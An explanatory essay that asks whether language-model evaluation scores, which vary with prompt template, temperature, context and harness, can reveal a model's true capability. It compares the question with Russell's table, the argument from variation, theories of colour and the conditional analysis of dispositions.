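# Whether evaluation results that vary with prompt, sampling and context can show what a language model can do

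## What an evaluation measures and why its result can change

A language model is a computer program that continues text. To evaluate one, people choose a set of tasks, give them to the model and mark its outputs by a rule they fixed beforehand. They usually report a single figure, such as the share of questions the model gets right on a benchmark (a standard set of questions with agreed answers), and others read that figure as a measure of what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that companies use them to decide whether it could take over some of their work.

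The same model may get a different score if an evaluator rewords the questions, puts other text in front of them or runs the test again. Perhaps one of these scores is the model's real level and the others are distortions of it, or perhaps there is no such level.

### How a language model produces an answer

The network at the centre of a language model does not work on letters or words. A separate piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The network takes the sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token on the list: the higher the score, the better that token fits as the next one. These scores (engineers call them logits) can be negative and have no fixed total, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has the score uᵢ, its probability is

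pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a number that the person running the model chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop stops when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network has scored the four candidates:

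| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The network's scores are the same in all four temperature columns, but two runs would draw the same word only about one time in three at temperature 1 and nine times in ten at 0.1. Once one run has drawn "all" and the other "the", the network is working from two different texts, so every later probability can differ. In a long calculation, an unlucky draw near the start can make the final answer wrong.

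An evaluator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and temperature sampling approaches it as τ approaches zero. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as deterministic, since the same model given the same text produces the same continuation. They add that people mostly avoid it in practice because the output is generic and repetitive. A stable score obtained this way therefore comes from a setting that many users never see. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee the best answer, because the most probable next token can begin a worse continuation.

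### Where the variation gets in

An evaluation result can change with the wording of the prompt as well as with random sampling. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish a query from the input built from it. In a test of addition, the query might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34. A model cannot receive the pair itself, so the evaluator has to write "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The fixed wording, with slots for the numbers, is a prompt template. Both templates carry the same query, but they produce different sequences of tokens, so the network's probabilities can differ from the first token of the answer onward.

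Templates also affect the marking. One of Jurafsky and Martin's templates lists two permitted answers, (P) and (N), and stops just after an opening bracket, so that a P or an N is very likely to come next. With a looser template, the model may give the same judgement in a form that the marking program rejects. Harding and Sharadin cite a similar case from Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 seemed to have got worse at a coding task between two updates because of a superficial change in how it laid out its code.

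Results also vary with the context, meaning everything else in the input. Chat products silently put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. Evaluators often add a few solved examples too. Examples with wrong answers can still improve the results, which suggests that examples help mainly by showing what the task is and what an answer should look like.

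The last source of variation is the harness, the software around the model. It determines whether the model can run code or look things up, how many attempts it gets and how many tokens of working it may produce before it has to answer. The token limit alone can change the result. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a higher limit raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

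Template, sampling settings, context and harness together make up the test conditions. They do not all disturb a score in the same way, and a little algebra from Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, helps here. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages out to zero. Repeat the exam often enough and the mean settles on θ. For a language model Jo and Wilson propose something closer to

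φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

for question i, where s is the effect of the wording, r the effect of settings such as temperature and g the effect of the context. (The harness can go where the dots are.) Only ε shrinks with repetition. An evaluator who asks one awkwardly worded question a thousand times gets a very precise estimate of θᵢ + s(xᵢ), and is no closer to θᵢ.

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the core function from tokens to scores, and they count even the tokenizer and the sampling procedure as background. They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model, and they accept that a sufficiently elaborate harness may amount to a new model. If a model needs a calculator to reach some evaluation score, then the score may belong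 to the model or to the model plus calculator, depending on what the evaluator counts as part of the model.

### What a model can do, tends to do and happens to do

Arguments about test scores often distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A propensity can lower a score while the capability stays the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age. Its allocations are worse than those it could produce if information about gender and age were absent.

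In the mathematical model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a system that takes too much risk and one that takes too little both miss the best option, and neither mistake shows that the system cannot multiply. The researchers also found that measures of capability and propensity together predicted success on tasks better than either kind alone.

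The second pair, competence and performance, comes from linguistics. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of it. People forget what they were saying, start again and reach the limits of their memory halfway through a sentence, so a recording of their speech is at best indirect evidence of the rules they have mastered.

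Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that tests of machines need the same distinction between performance and competence. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity. Yet in experiments where they only have to look, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that poor motor control was hiding what they knew. The distinction can also help show that a competence is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't need to speak, it became more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing.

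Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence so as to avoid the dispute over whether language models "know" anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who panics performs badly despite having it. They complain that researchers who study language models guard against mistaking good performance for competence, but mostly forget that a competent model can also perform badly.

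In one example, Hu and Frank tested grammar in two ways. One method shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, presumably because choosing a number is an extra task on top of the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other such influences, including tokenization and context length.

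The distinction between competence and performance is not the same as the one between capability and propensity. A model that declines a question it could answer correctly is showing a propensity. A model that assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences but fails when told to "reply with 1 or 2" fails because of the response format, not because of a propensity. An evaluation marks both as failures. The definition of competence also depends on "ideal conditions", and there is no agreed list of these for language models. Millière and Rathkopf count a tight limit on how much working a model can write out as an obstacle, but someone else could count a longer limit as help.

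### Four things "true capability" could mean

The most modest proposal is that a model's capability is its score on a standard test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) takes this view, defining capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Anyone can check such a claim by rerunning the protocol. The drawback is that the capability changes whenever the protocol does. Harding and Sharadin would not accept this, because they want an account that explains how a capability can stay the same while the ways of bringing it out differ.

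Alternatively, the true level could be the average over many conditions. This is the "true score" of the exam tradition, and Jo and Wilson explain that it assumes the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. Benchmarks typically contain one phrasing per question, so they usually lack the data to check this. Somebody also has to decide which conditions to include in the average and how much weight to give each one.

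A third reading takes the best score under any condition. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners understand capability this way, so that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. They find the view too generous, since a model can succeed by coincidence. Another problem is that no run of failures can rule out a capability, because there are always conditions nobody has tried, even though one good set of results can establish it. On this reading, a capability resembles what philosophers call a disposition, such as the fragility a glass has whether or not anyone drops it.

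Finally, true capability could be an internal competence that lies behind all the scores, but it is hard to know where to look for it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities that a model assigns to whole strings of text. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reads competence from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Models looked better by that measure than by their prompted answers, and extra training in following instructions improved the answers but hardly changed the internal results. This is suggestive, but a network can't necessarily use the information that a researcher finds inside it to produce an answer. Statisticians use item response theory to infer a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson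 point out that this method can assign different abilities to two models with equal accuracy if the questions they miss differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones.

An invented example shows how far apart the four readings can come. Two models take the same test, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 72 | 68 |
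| Reworded template | 48 | 70 |
| Standard template after a long system prompt | 58 | 71 |
| Standard template with tools | 82 | 75 |
| *Average of the four* | 65 | 71 |
| *Best of the four* | 82 | 75 |
| *Correct answer readable from internal activations* | 78 | 85 |

Model A wins on the standard test and on the best score, and Model B wins on the average and on the internal measure, even though all the arithmetic is correct. The average is also less neutral than it seems, because it gives each of the four conditions equal weight. If tools were available in a little over 60% of uses, with the rest split evenly among the other three conditions, Model A would also win on an average weighted by use. And A's best score is higher than its score on the internal measure, most likely because tools raised it. Someone who sees no reason to prefer any of these conditions may conclude that none of the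 scores shows how good the models really are. Philosophers of perception call this inference the argument from variation.

In practice, people have reasons to prefer one number over another, depending on what they want it for. A company that buys a model to sort its customers' letters wants to know how the model will usually perform on those letters, in the product as the vendor has set it up. Harding and Sharadin call this a deployment-specific ability, and an average over realistic conditions comes close to it. If the company has no use for tools, it should take Model B. A safety assessor who worries about misuse wants to know the most that a model could do, since a determined user will try other wordings and add tools. For some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, Harding and Sharadin allow that a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. The assessor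 has to record 82 for Model A and treat it as a minimum, since a fifth condition might have produced a higher score.

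## Russell's table and the argument from variation

Philosophers have debated the argument from variation since ancient Greece, mostly as it applies to how things look. Bertrand Russell gives a well-known modern version, about the table he is sitting at, in "Appearance and Reality", the opening chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

The table is oblong, brown and shiny. Russell believes it is the same brown all over, yet the parts that reflect the light look much brighter than the rest, and some look white. When he moves, the bright patches move too. If several people look at the table at the same time, no two of them see quite the same distribution of colours, because no two can look from the same place. The colour also looks different in artificial light or through blue spectacles. In the dark there is no colour at all, although the table feels the same.

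Russell allows that in everyday talk "the colour of the table" means the colour it seems to have to a normal spectator, from an ordinary point of view, in the usual light. But he sees no reason to treat that colour as more real than those that appear under other conditions, so "to avoid favouritism" he denies that the table has any one colour in itself.

The argument from variation can be set out in four lines:

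1. The table appears to have different colours in different conditions.
2. At most one of these can be the colour it really has.
3. Nothing privileges any of the conditions: there is no good reason to treat one of them as showing how the table really is.
4. Therefore no appearance shows the table's real colour.

Russell's own conclusion is stronger than line 4. He claims that the table itself has no one colour, whereas line 4 (we can't tell its colour from any look of it) is a claim about our evidence. He is more careful about shape. From almost every position, a rectangular table top looks as if it had two acute angles and two obtuse ones, and its parallel sides seem to converge. Russell concludes only that we never see its real shape and have to infer it from the shapes we do see.

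A coin shows how such an inference can work. From straight above it looks circular. From 60 degrees off the vertical it looks like an ellipse half as tall as it is wide, and from 80 degrees the height is about a sixth of the width. For a viewer who is not too close, the ratio of height to width is the cosine of the viewing angle. Someone who had only the two slanted views could divide each ratio by the cosine of its angle and get 1 both times, which is the ratio for a circle. This calculation treats no view as privileged, but it requires the angles. A viewer who doesn't know where she is standing can't tell a tilted circle from an ellipse seen face-on. So line 4 holds only for appearances taken one at a time. Someone who knows how the conditions affect the appearance may be able to learn from several appearances together what no single one reveals.

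### The sceptics, and what Berkeley conceded

Greek philosophers disagreed about what follows when appearances conflict. *Objects of Perception*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a fragment in which Democritus says that colours and tastes exist only by convention and that in reality there are atoms and empty space. Protagoras accepted every appearance as true, but only for the person who has it. *A summary of Myles Burnyeat's article 'Knowledge is Perception'*, from the University of Vermont, explains his view with the example of a mouse, which can be both large and small without contradiction as long as we say what we are comparing it with.

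The ancient sceptics declined to choose between conflicting appearances. Sextus Empiricus, writing in about 200 CE, collected ten standard patterns of argument from such conflicts. In one of his examples, a tower looks round from a distance and square from close up. Anyone who tries to settle such a conflict is also looking from some position, so they are a party to the dispute and can't judge it. The sceptic therefore suspends judgement about what the tower is really like. He can still act, because he goes by appearances, as Barney notes in *Appearances and Impressions*.

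George Berkeley, an Irish bishop, wanted a much bolder result. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Philonous speaks for Berkeley and Hylas for people who believe in matter. Philonous asks Hylas to suppose that one of his hands is hot and the other cold, and that he puts both into the same lukewarm water. The water will feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, and it can't really be both. On colour, Hylas admits that the red and purple of the clouds are only apparent, and proposes that a thing's real colours are those we see from as near as possible. Philonous replies that a microscope takes us nearer still and often shows different colours. Russell uses the microscope in the same way against the table's smooth surface, and adds that a stronger microscope would change the view again.

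Philonous treats these cases as proof that heat and colour exist only in the mind. Berkeley was more cautious three years earlier, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He first argues that if variation proves that colour and taste are in the mind, it proves the same of shape and motion, which also appear different from different places. But in section 15 he concedes that this argument doesn't prove that the object has no colour, only that "we do not know by sense which is the true extension or colour".

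Berkeley believed the bolder conclusion for a separate reason. He held that colours, shapes and other sensible qualities are ideas, and that an idea can't exist in something that doesn't perceive. Someone who accepts this doesn't need the lukewarm water example. If we reject it, the water and cloud examples leave open which appearance is correct. Russell's charge of favouritism has the same limit, because the table could have a particular colour even if we had no reason to choose that colour over the others.

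### The argument from illusion

Philosophers often discuss the argument from variation together with the argument from illusion, which starts from a case where we already know how the thing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) uses a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. The argument goes like this:

- The wall looks yellow to a viewer, though it is white.
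- Whenever something looks yellow to a person, she is directly aware of something that is yellow.
- The wall isn't yellow, so the yellow thing is not the wall, and she is not directly aware of the wall.
- Seeing a wall in ordinary light is too similar to this for a different account to apply. So nobody is ever directly aware of walls.

Russell called the things we are directly aware of "sense-data". The second step relies on what Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle: if something appears to a person to have a sensible quality, she is aware of something that does have that quality. C. D. Broad supported the principle with a tilted penny. He asked why the penny looks elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before his mind. Many philosophers reject the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one objection with an example from football.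 To say that David Beckham has a beautiful free kick is to say that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he owns an object called a kick. Likewise, someone who "has a yellow appearance" may only be seeing in a certain way, with no yellow object involved.

The argument may fail even if the principle is true. French and Walters, in *The Invalidity of the Argument from Illusion*, point out that "the yellow thing is not the wall" does not imply "she is not aware of the wall", because she might be aware of both. If somebody covers a white wall with yellow film, we see something yellow and still see the wall through it. A defender of the argument could add what they call the Exclusion Assumption, that awareness of the yellow thing rules out direct awareness of the wall. French and Walters don't claim to refute this assumption, but they say it is far from obvious and needs its own argument.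 A defender could instead say that we are directly aware of a square thing only if something looks square to us. That would mean we can't see a square box when something in front of it hides its shape.

None of this damages the argument from variation, which doesn't use the Phenomenal Principle. Its conclusion is about which property a thing has, not about what we are aware of when we look. The argument also doesn't require us to know that the wall is white. An evaluator who already knew a model's real level could call a low score misleading, as we call the yellow look of the wall misleading, but usually she has only the various scores.

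### Replies to the argument from variation

Most people would say that some conditions are better than others for judging colour. People don't usually choose paint under a street lamp, and Mizrahi (2022) gives natural daylight a special role in telling us about colour. A navy sock and a black one look the same under a weak bulb but different at the window, so daylight reveals a real difference that the bulb hides. But some pairs of surfaces match in daylight and look different under a lamp. In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave a harder case, a fish that looks brightly multicoloured a thousand feet down and a muddy greyish white on the deck of a boat. The light on deck is normal for us, but the fish never lives in it. Standard conditions can settle how we use the word "colour" without showing that the colour we see on deck is the fish's real colour.

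Austin denied that our senses deceive us when a thing's look changes. A straight stick looks bent in water, and this surprises nobody who knows about water, because that is how a straight stick in water ought to look. "It looks white from here" and "it looks brown from there" are both true and don't contradict each other. Austin is right about this, but his reply works so well for the stick because we can take the stick out and lay a ruler along it. Where nobody has an independent way to check, we can accept his reply and still not know which property the thing has.

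In one such case from colour science, people with normal colour vision look at the same green chip in excellent light and disagree about its colour. One sees pure green, and another sees green with a little blue in it. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, who hold that colours are physical properties of surfaces, accept that one of the two may be right and the other slightly wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. They can grant all four lines of the argument and still say that the chip has one true colour. Similarly, if two thermometers in a bath differ by half a degree, we don't conclude that the water has no temperature.

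Jonathan Cohen, in *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, thinks that variation remains a powerful obstacle to this kind of physicalism. He is concerned with what would make it true that one viewer is right and the other wrong, more than with how we could find out. A review of Cohen's *The Red and the Real* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces this to the principle that we should avoid ad hoc stipulation where possible. Declaring one normal viewer correct looks like such a stipulation. When two thermometers differ, by contrast, we have a theory of heat that specifies what both are meant to measure, and we could build a third, better one. Still, Cohen's failure to imagine what makes one viewer right is weak evidence that nothing does. Watkins and Shech (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Color*, also defend the view that colours don't depend on how anyone experiences them, and admit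 that theirs is a minority opinion.

Cohen's own solution is to reject line 2. Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, holds that colours consist in relations to perceivers and circumstances. Nobody is a teacher by virtue of her internal make-up alone, since being a teacher takes students. In the same way the chip is pure green for one viewer in these conditions and bluish green for another, and both are right, just as Protagoras would have said. (A close relative of this view treats colour as a disposition to look a certain way, comparable to the fragility of a glass.)

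The main objection to Cohen's view is that it makes it hard to be wrong about a colour. If the white wall really is yellow for me in this light, I made no mistake in calling it yellow. Cohen replies that in ordinary talk we mean the colour a thing has for the perceivers and conditions that matter in the conversation, so I can still be mistaken about that. Critics answer that this again favours some conditions over others, which he had argued against. Cohen can partly escape this criticism, because he needs the choice only to explain how we talk, not to say which colour is real.

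Mark Eli Kalderon, in *Monism and Pluralism*, describes a view on which the chip has several colours at once. On this view, the whole surface is both pure green and bluish green, and would be even if nobody ever looked. Kalderon and Hilbert explain the disagreement between viewers by "selection", in which each visual system picks out some of the colours that are there, as a radio picks up one of the many signals in a room. This keeps colours outside the mind, a position Kalderon wants to defend against the problem of conflicting appearances.

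Pluralism also has to explain why colours seem to exclude one another. Nothing looks both pure green and bluish green to the same person at the same time. Pluralists answer that colours exclude each other only within one family, the range that a given visual system can pick out, and that colours from different families can share a surface. This view implies a very large number of colours, since every possible kind of eye might have its own family. Error becomes rare on this view too, unless pluralists can say when a visual system is picking out a colour and when it is malfunctioning.

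### If it were really brown, it would always look brown

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, asked why the argument has convinced so many people who agree about little else. In "Conflicting Appearances", a lecture in the *Proceedings of the British Academy* (1981), he noted that the same starting point led some philosophers to relativism, others to scepticism, and Plato to deny that perception could ever be knowledge. He argued that they shared a rarely stated assumption that if a thing really had some quality, it would appear to have it to everyone, in all conditions. He thought the assumption came from picturing perception as looking through a clear window that contributes nothing to the view.

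With this assumption, the strong conclusion follows without the premise about favouritism. If the table were really brown, it would always look brown. It doesn't, so it isn't really brown. But the assumption is hard to believe once it is stated. Brown tables look black in the dark, and that is no reason to think they lose their colour. Without the assumption, the argument supports only the conclusion that Berkeley conceded, that we don't know which appearance is correct.

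Burnyeat also checked philosophers' centuries-old example that people with jaundice see everything as yellow. He found that they don't, according to a review of his *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So even line 1, the least controversial part of the argument, needs evidence in each case.

### The same argument about a model's scores

For language models the argument becomes:

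1. The model gets different scores on the same queries in different test conditions.
2. At most one of these scores can be its true level.
3. Nothing privileges any of the test conditions.
4. Therefore no score shows the model's true level.

The first premise is often true, but someone has to check it, as in the jaundice example. GPT-4's apparent decline at coding, for instance, came from a change in how it formatted its code.

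The second premise depends on what a score describes. "72% with the standard template" and "48% with the reworded one" can both be true of the invented Model A, just as a woman can be your sister and not mine. They conflict only if each is meant to describe the model apart from any conditions. Identifying a model's capability with its score under a stated protocol applies Cohen's view to scores and raises a similar difficulty about error. Every properly run test would be right about its own protocol, so no test could underestimate a model, although developers often find that one has. A pluralist would say that Model A has several capabilities, such as arithmetic with a calculator and arithmetic without. This seems right for tools. Model A's score of 82 with tools may belong to the model and its tools together, as the yellow belongs to the wall and the film together. Pluralism is less convincing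 for two wordings of one question, because a separate capability for each wording would explain nothing.

There is no obvious counterpart of daylight to refute the third premise. A standard template is usually just the one that was published first. But the point about the socks still applies. If two models both score zero under a tight token limit, but 20 and 60 under a looser one, the looser limit reveals a difference that the tight one hid. As with daylight, this won't rank all conditions, because another pair of models might score the same under the looser limit and differently under the tight one. Purposes can also single out a condition. Russell remarks that a painter wants to know how things seem and a practical man wants to know what they are. The letter-sorting company and the safety assessor differ in a similar way. Each has found the right condition for a particular question, but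 this doesn't show that either condition reveals the model's true level.

That leaves the step to the conclusion. With the coin, several views together gave the shape although none was privileged, so perhaps several scores together could give the true level. In Jo and Wilson's equation the effects of wording, settings and context play the part of the viewing angle. Suppose that only the wording changes. Then, leaving random error aside, Model A's scores with the standard and the reworded template give

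72 = θ + s₁
48 = θ + s₂

where θ is the true level and s₁ and s₂ are the effects of the two wordings. Subtraction shows that the first wording is worth 24 points more than the second. It doesn't show whether the first one helped or the second one hurt, so θ could be 72, 48, 60 or something else. A third wording adds an equation and another unknown. However many wordings the evaluator tries, she has one unknown too many. Geometry tells us that a coin seen from straight above keeps its proportions, but no theory says which wording has an effect of zero. The exam tradition's assumption that these effects cancel out amounts to choosing the average as the true level.

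The equations don't show that there is no θ, any more than the lukewarm water supported Berkeley's conclusion. They are compatible with a true level that nobody can locate from scores alone, and equally with θ being a convenient number for bookkeeping that corresponds to nothing in the model. Denying that there is a true level requires a further argument, for example that "can multiply" has no definite meaning until we say how much working the model may write and whether it has a calculator. Anyone who thinks there is a true level needs some idea of what it consists in, such as an internal competence.

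If the true level exists but is unknown, an evaluator can be wrong about it, and she might correct the error with another kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the network. If there is no such level, further tests will only show how the model behaves in more conditions. She should then choose the conditions that fit her purpose and report them with the score.

### A success and a failure are not like two looks

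Nothing about a brown look or a white look of the table makes one better evidence of its colour than the other, but a model's success is often better evidence of what it can do than its failure. Suppose a model without tools is asked to multiply 7,316 by 4,829. If it answers 35,328,964, we need to explain how it got all eight digits right. If it answers wrongly, it may be unable to multiply, but the cause may also be an unlucky sample, a token limit or a confusing instruction.

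A correct answer can be much stronger evidence of ability than a wrong answer is of inability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that can do such sums gets this one right 60% of the time in the test conditions, and that a model that can't gets it right once in a million tries. A correct answer is then 600,000 times as likely from the first model as from the second, while a wrong answer is only about 2.5 times as likely from the second as from the first. If the attempts are independent, it takes 15 failures to outweigh one success. Often they aren't independent, and if one clumsy wording makes the model fail every time, a thousand failures with that wording are little more evidence than one.

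When guessing is easy, a correct answer is not much stronger evidence than a wrong one. Suppose a capable model is right 60% of the time. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing is right 25% of the time, so a correct answer favours capability by 2.4 to 1 and a wrong one counts against it by about 1.9 to 1. The two results have nearly equal weight, as two views of Russell's table do. A correct answer may also be an accident or a copy of one in the training data, and is then little evidence of whether the model can multiply.

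The asymmetry also does not extend to propensities. A model offered a choice between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $30 might take the $10 under one wording and the gamble under another. Each choice shows that the model can make it, but neither is better evidence of how much risk the model tends to take. The comparison with Russell's table still holds for questions about propensities.

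## A packed glass and a switched wire: what dispositions are

A wine glass breaks when it falls on a stone floor and survives a fall onto carpet. We expect both results from a fragile glass, so we don't ask which one shows what the glass is really like. The opposite results would be more puzzling.

The argument from variation assumes that at most one of several differing appearances can be correct. That holds for brown and white as the colour of a table, but "breaks on stone" and "survives on carpet" describe what the glass does under different conditions, and one property of the glass explains both. Philosophers call such a property a disposition and describe it by a stimulus, such as a blow, and a manifestation, such as breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object never needs to actually do anything to have the dispositions it has. If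 a model's capability is a disposition, one property might likewise explain the invented Model A's scores of 72 and 48 with two templates, so the scores need not conflict.

### The simple conditional analysis

In the 1920s and 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to tie dispositions to test results. His rule for solubility was that if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule gives no verdict on a sugar lump that stays dry. Carnap accepted this gap, but many others wanted to call the dry lump soluble too. They moved from what happens in a test to what would happen:

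*A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C came about.*

This is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed. To apply it to a glass, we spell out "fragile" as "disposed to break when struck" and then replace that with "would break if struck". On the usual theory of "would" sentences, this is true if the glass breaks in all the possible situations in which something strikes it and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one.

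C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. Call a wire live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's wire is dead, but it is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes it live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so it counts as live under the analysis, even though it is dead while nothing touches it. Martin also imagined the machine on a reverse cycle, connected to a live wire that it makes dead as soon as a conductor touches it. That live wire counts as dead under the analysis.

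The live-wire case seems to need a machine that reacts instantly. If there is any delay, some current flows and the analysis gives the right answer. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, removed this difficulty by changing the response to enough current for long enough to electrocute someone, rather than any current at all. That takes a moment, so a fast circuit-breaker can interrupt it. A live wire with a good circuit-breaker, an ordinary device, would not electrocute the person who touched it.

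Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird found a problem in an even more ordinary case, a glass in good packing material. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile, which is why someone packed it. Johnston called the packing a mask, and Bird called it an antidote. The circuit-breaker changes the wire, whereas the packing leaves the glass as it was and interrupts the process by which a blow would break it. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that we need this distinction to predict what will happen next time. A thing that has lost its disposition won't respond to the next blow either, but a masked one may respond once the mask is gone. He adds that masks are often partial. Bubble wrap might lower the chance of breaking from 10% to 1%, or make the glass chip instead of shatter.

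Things can also break without being fragile. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man known as the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes and tears the dish apart. With the Hater nearby, the dish would end up broken if struck. Philosophers call him a mimicker because he produces the outward sign of a disposition that the dish lacks. Lewis wasn't sure whether calling this dish fragile would be false or only misleading. He thought it depended on whether the word "fragile" requires breaking by the usual process, and he pointed out that other words don't require this. We call HIV a lethal virus, for example, even though it mostly kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

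### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis looked for the property of the glass that would join with a blow to cause the breaking. He called it the causal basis of the fragility, and in a glass it is presumably something about the molecular structure. A sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass might resolve to toughen it by a spell the moment anything strikes it. The glass would then survive, because it would lose its causal basis. Lewis's idea was to ask what would happen if it kept it. With a few words changed, his analysis is:

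*A thing x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x has, at t, some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until some later time t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r.*

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. The time t′ only has to be late enough for the process to finish. Suppose breaking takes two properties, B and B′, and the glass has only B but would acquire B′ if struck. B would then be part of the cause of the breaking, although the glass isn't yet fragile. Lewis therefore requires the cause to be "x-complete", which means that B must include everything intrinsic to the glass that the breaking needs.

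We can't simply ask what the glass would do if something struck it and its intrinsic character stayed exactly the same. As Lewis points out, such a glass couldn't break, because bending, vibrating and cracking would all change its intrinsic character.

The live wire on the reverse cycle has a suitable B, such as free electrons, and would conduct if it kept B. The dead wire has no such property until something touches it. Both answers are now right. The packed glass, however, would keep its molecular structure throughout the blow and still not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that makes the sound, and that structure would be among the causes of its breaking.

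| Case | Usual verdict | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire on an electro-fink | dead | live | dead |
| Live wire on the reverse cycle | live | dead | live |
| Fragile glass in packing | fragile | not fragile | not fragile |
| Styrofoam dish near its Hater | not fragile | fragile | fragile |

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, gives another example of mimicking, from Toby Handfield and Bird. A grenade with a sensitive detonator is attached to an iron cooking pot. Nobody would call the pot fragile, but it would break if struck, and it would keep its causal basis until it broke.

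Lewis thought that masks raised only a question of how to define a disposition. We can define a poison as something disposed to kill if swallowed, and add that antidotes mask this disposition. Or we can define it as something disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote, which leaves nothing to mask. He preferred the second definition. By the same approach, the packed glass would be disposed to break when struck without packing, but perhaps not disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as hard to reconcile with Lewis's treatment of finks. He had argued that the sorcerer's glass must be disposed to break because an identical glass off the same production line is. By that reasoning, the packed glass must also be disposed to break when struck, because identical unpacked glasses certainly are.

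### Is the packed glass disposed to break?

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by applying Lewis's book-keeping to every case. They say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing, which it would do. Similarly, Choi holds that the styrofoam dish near its Hater is disposed to break when struck, but not when struck in the Hater's absence. In each case the disposition and the "would" sentence agree as long as both mention the same circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this approach has the advantage of treating finks, masks and mimickers alike, whereas Lewis needed a different device for almost every kind of case.

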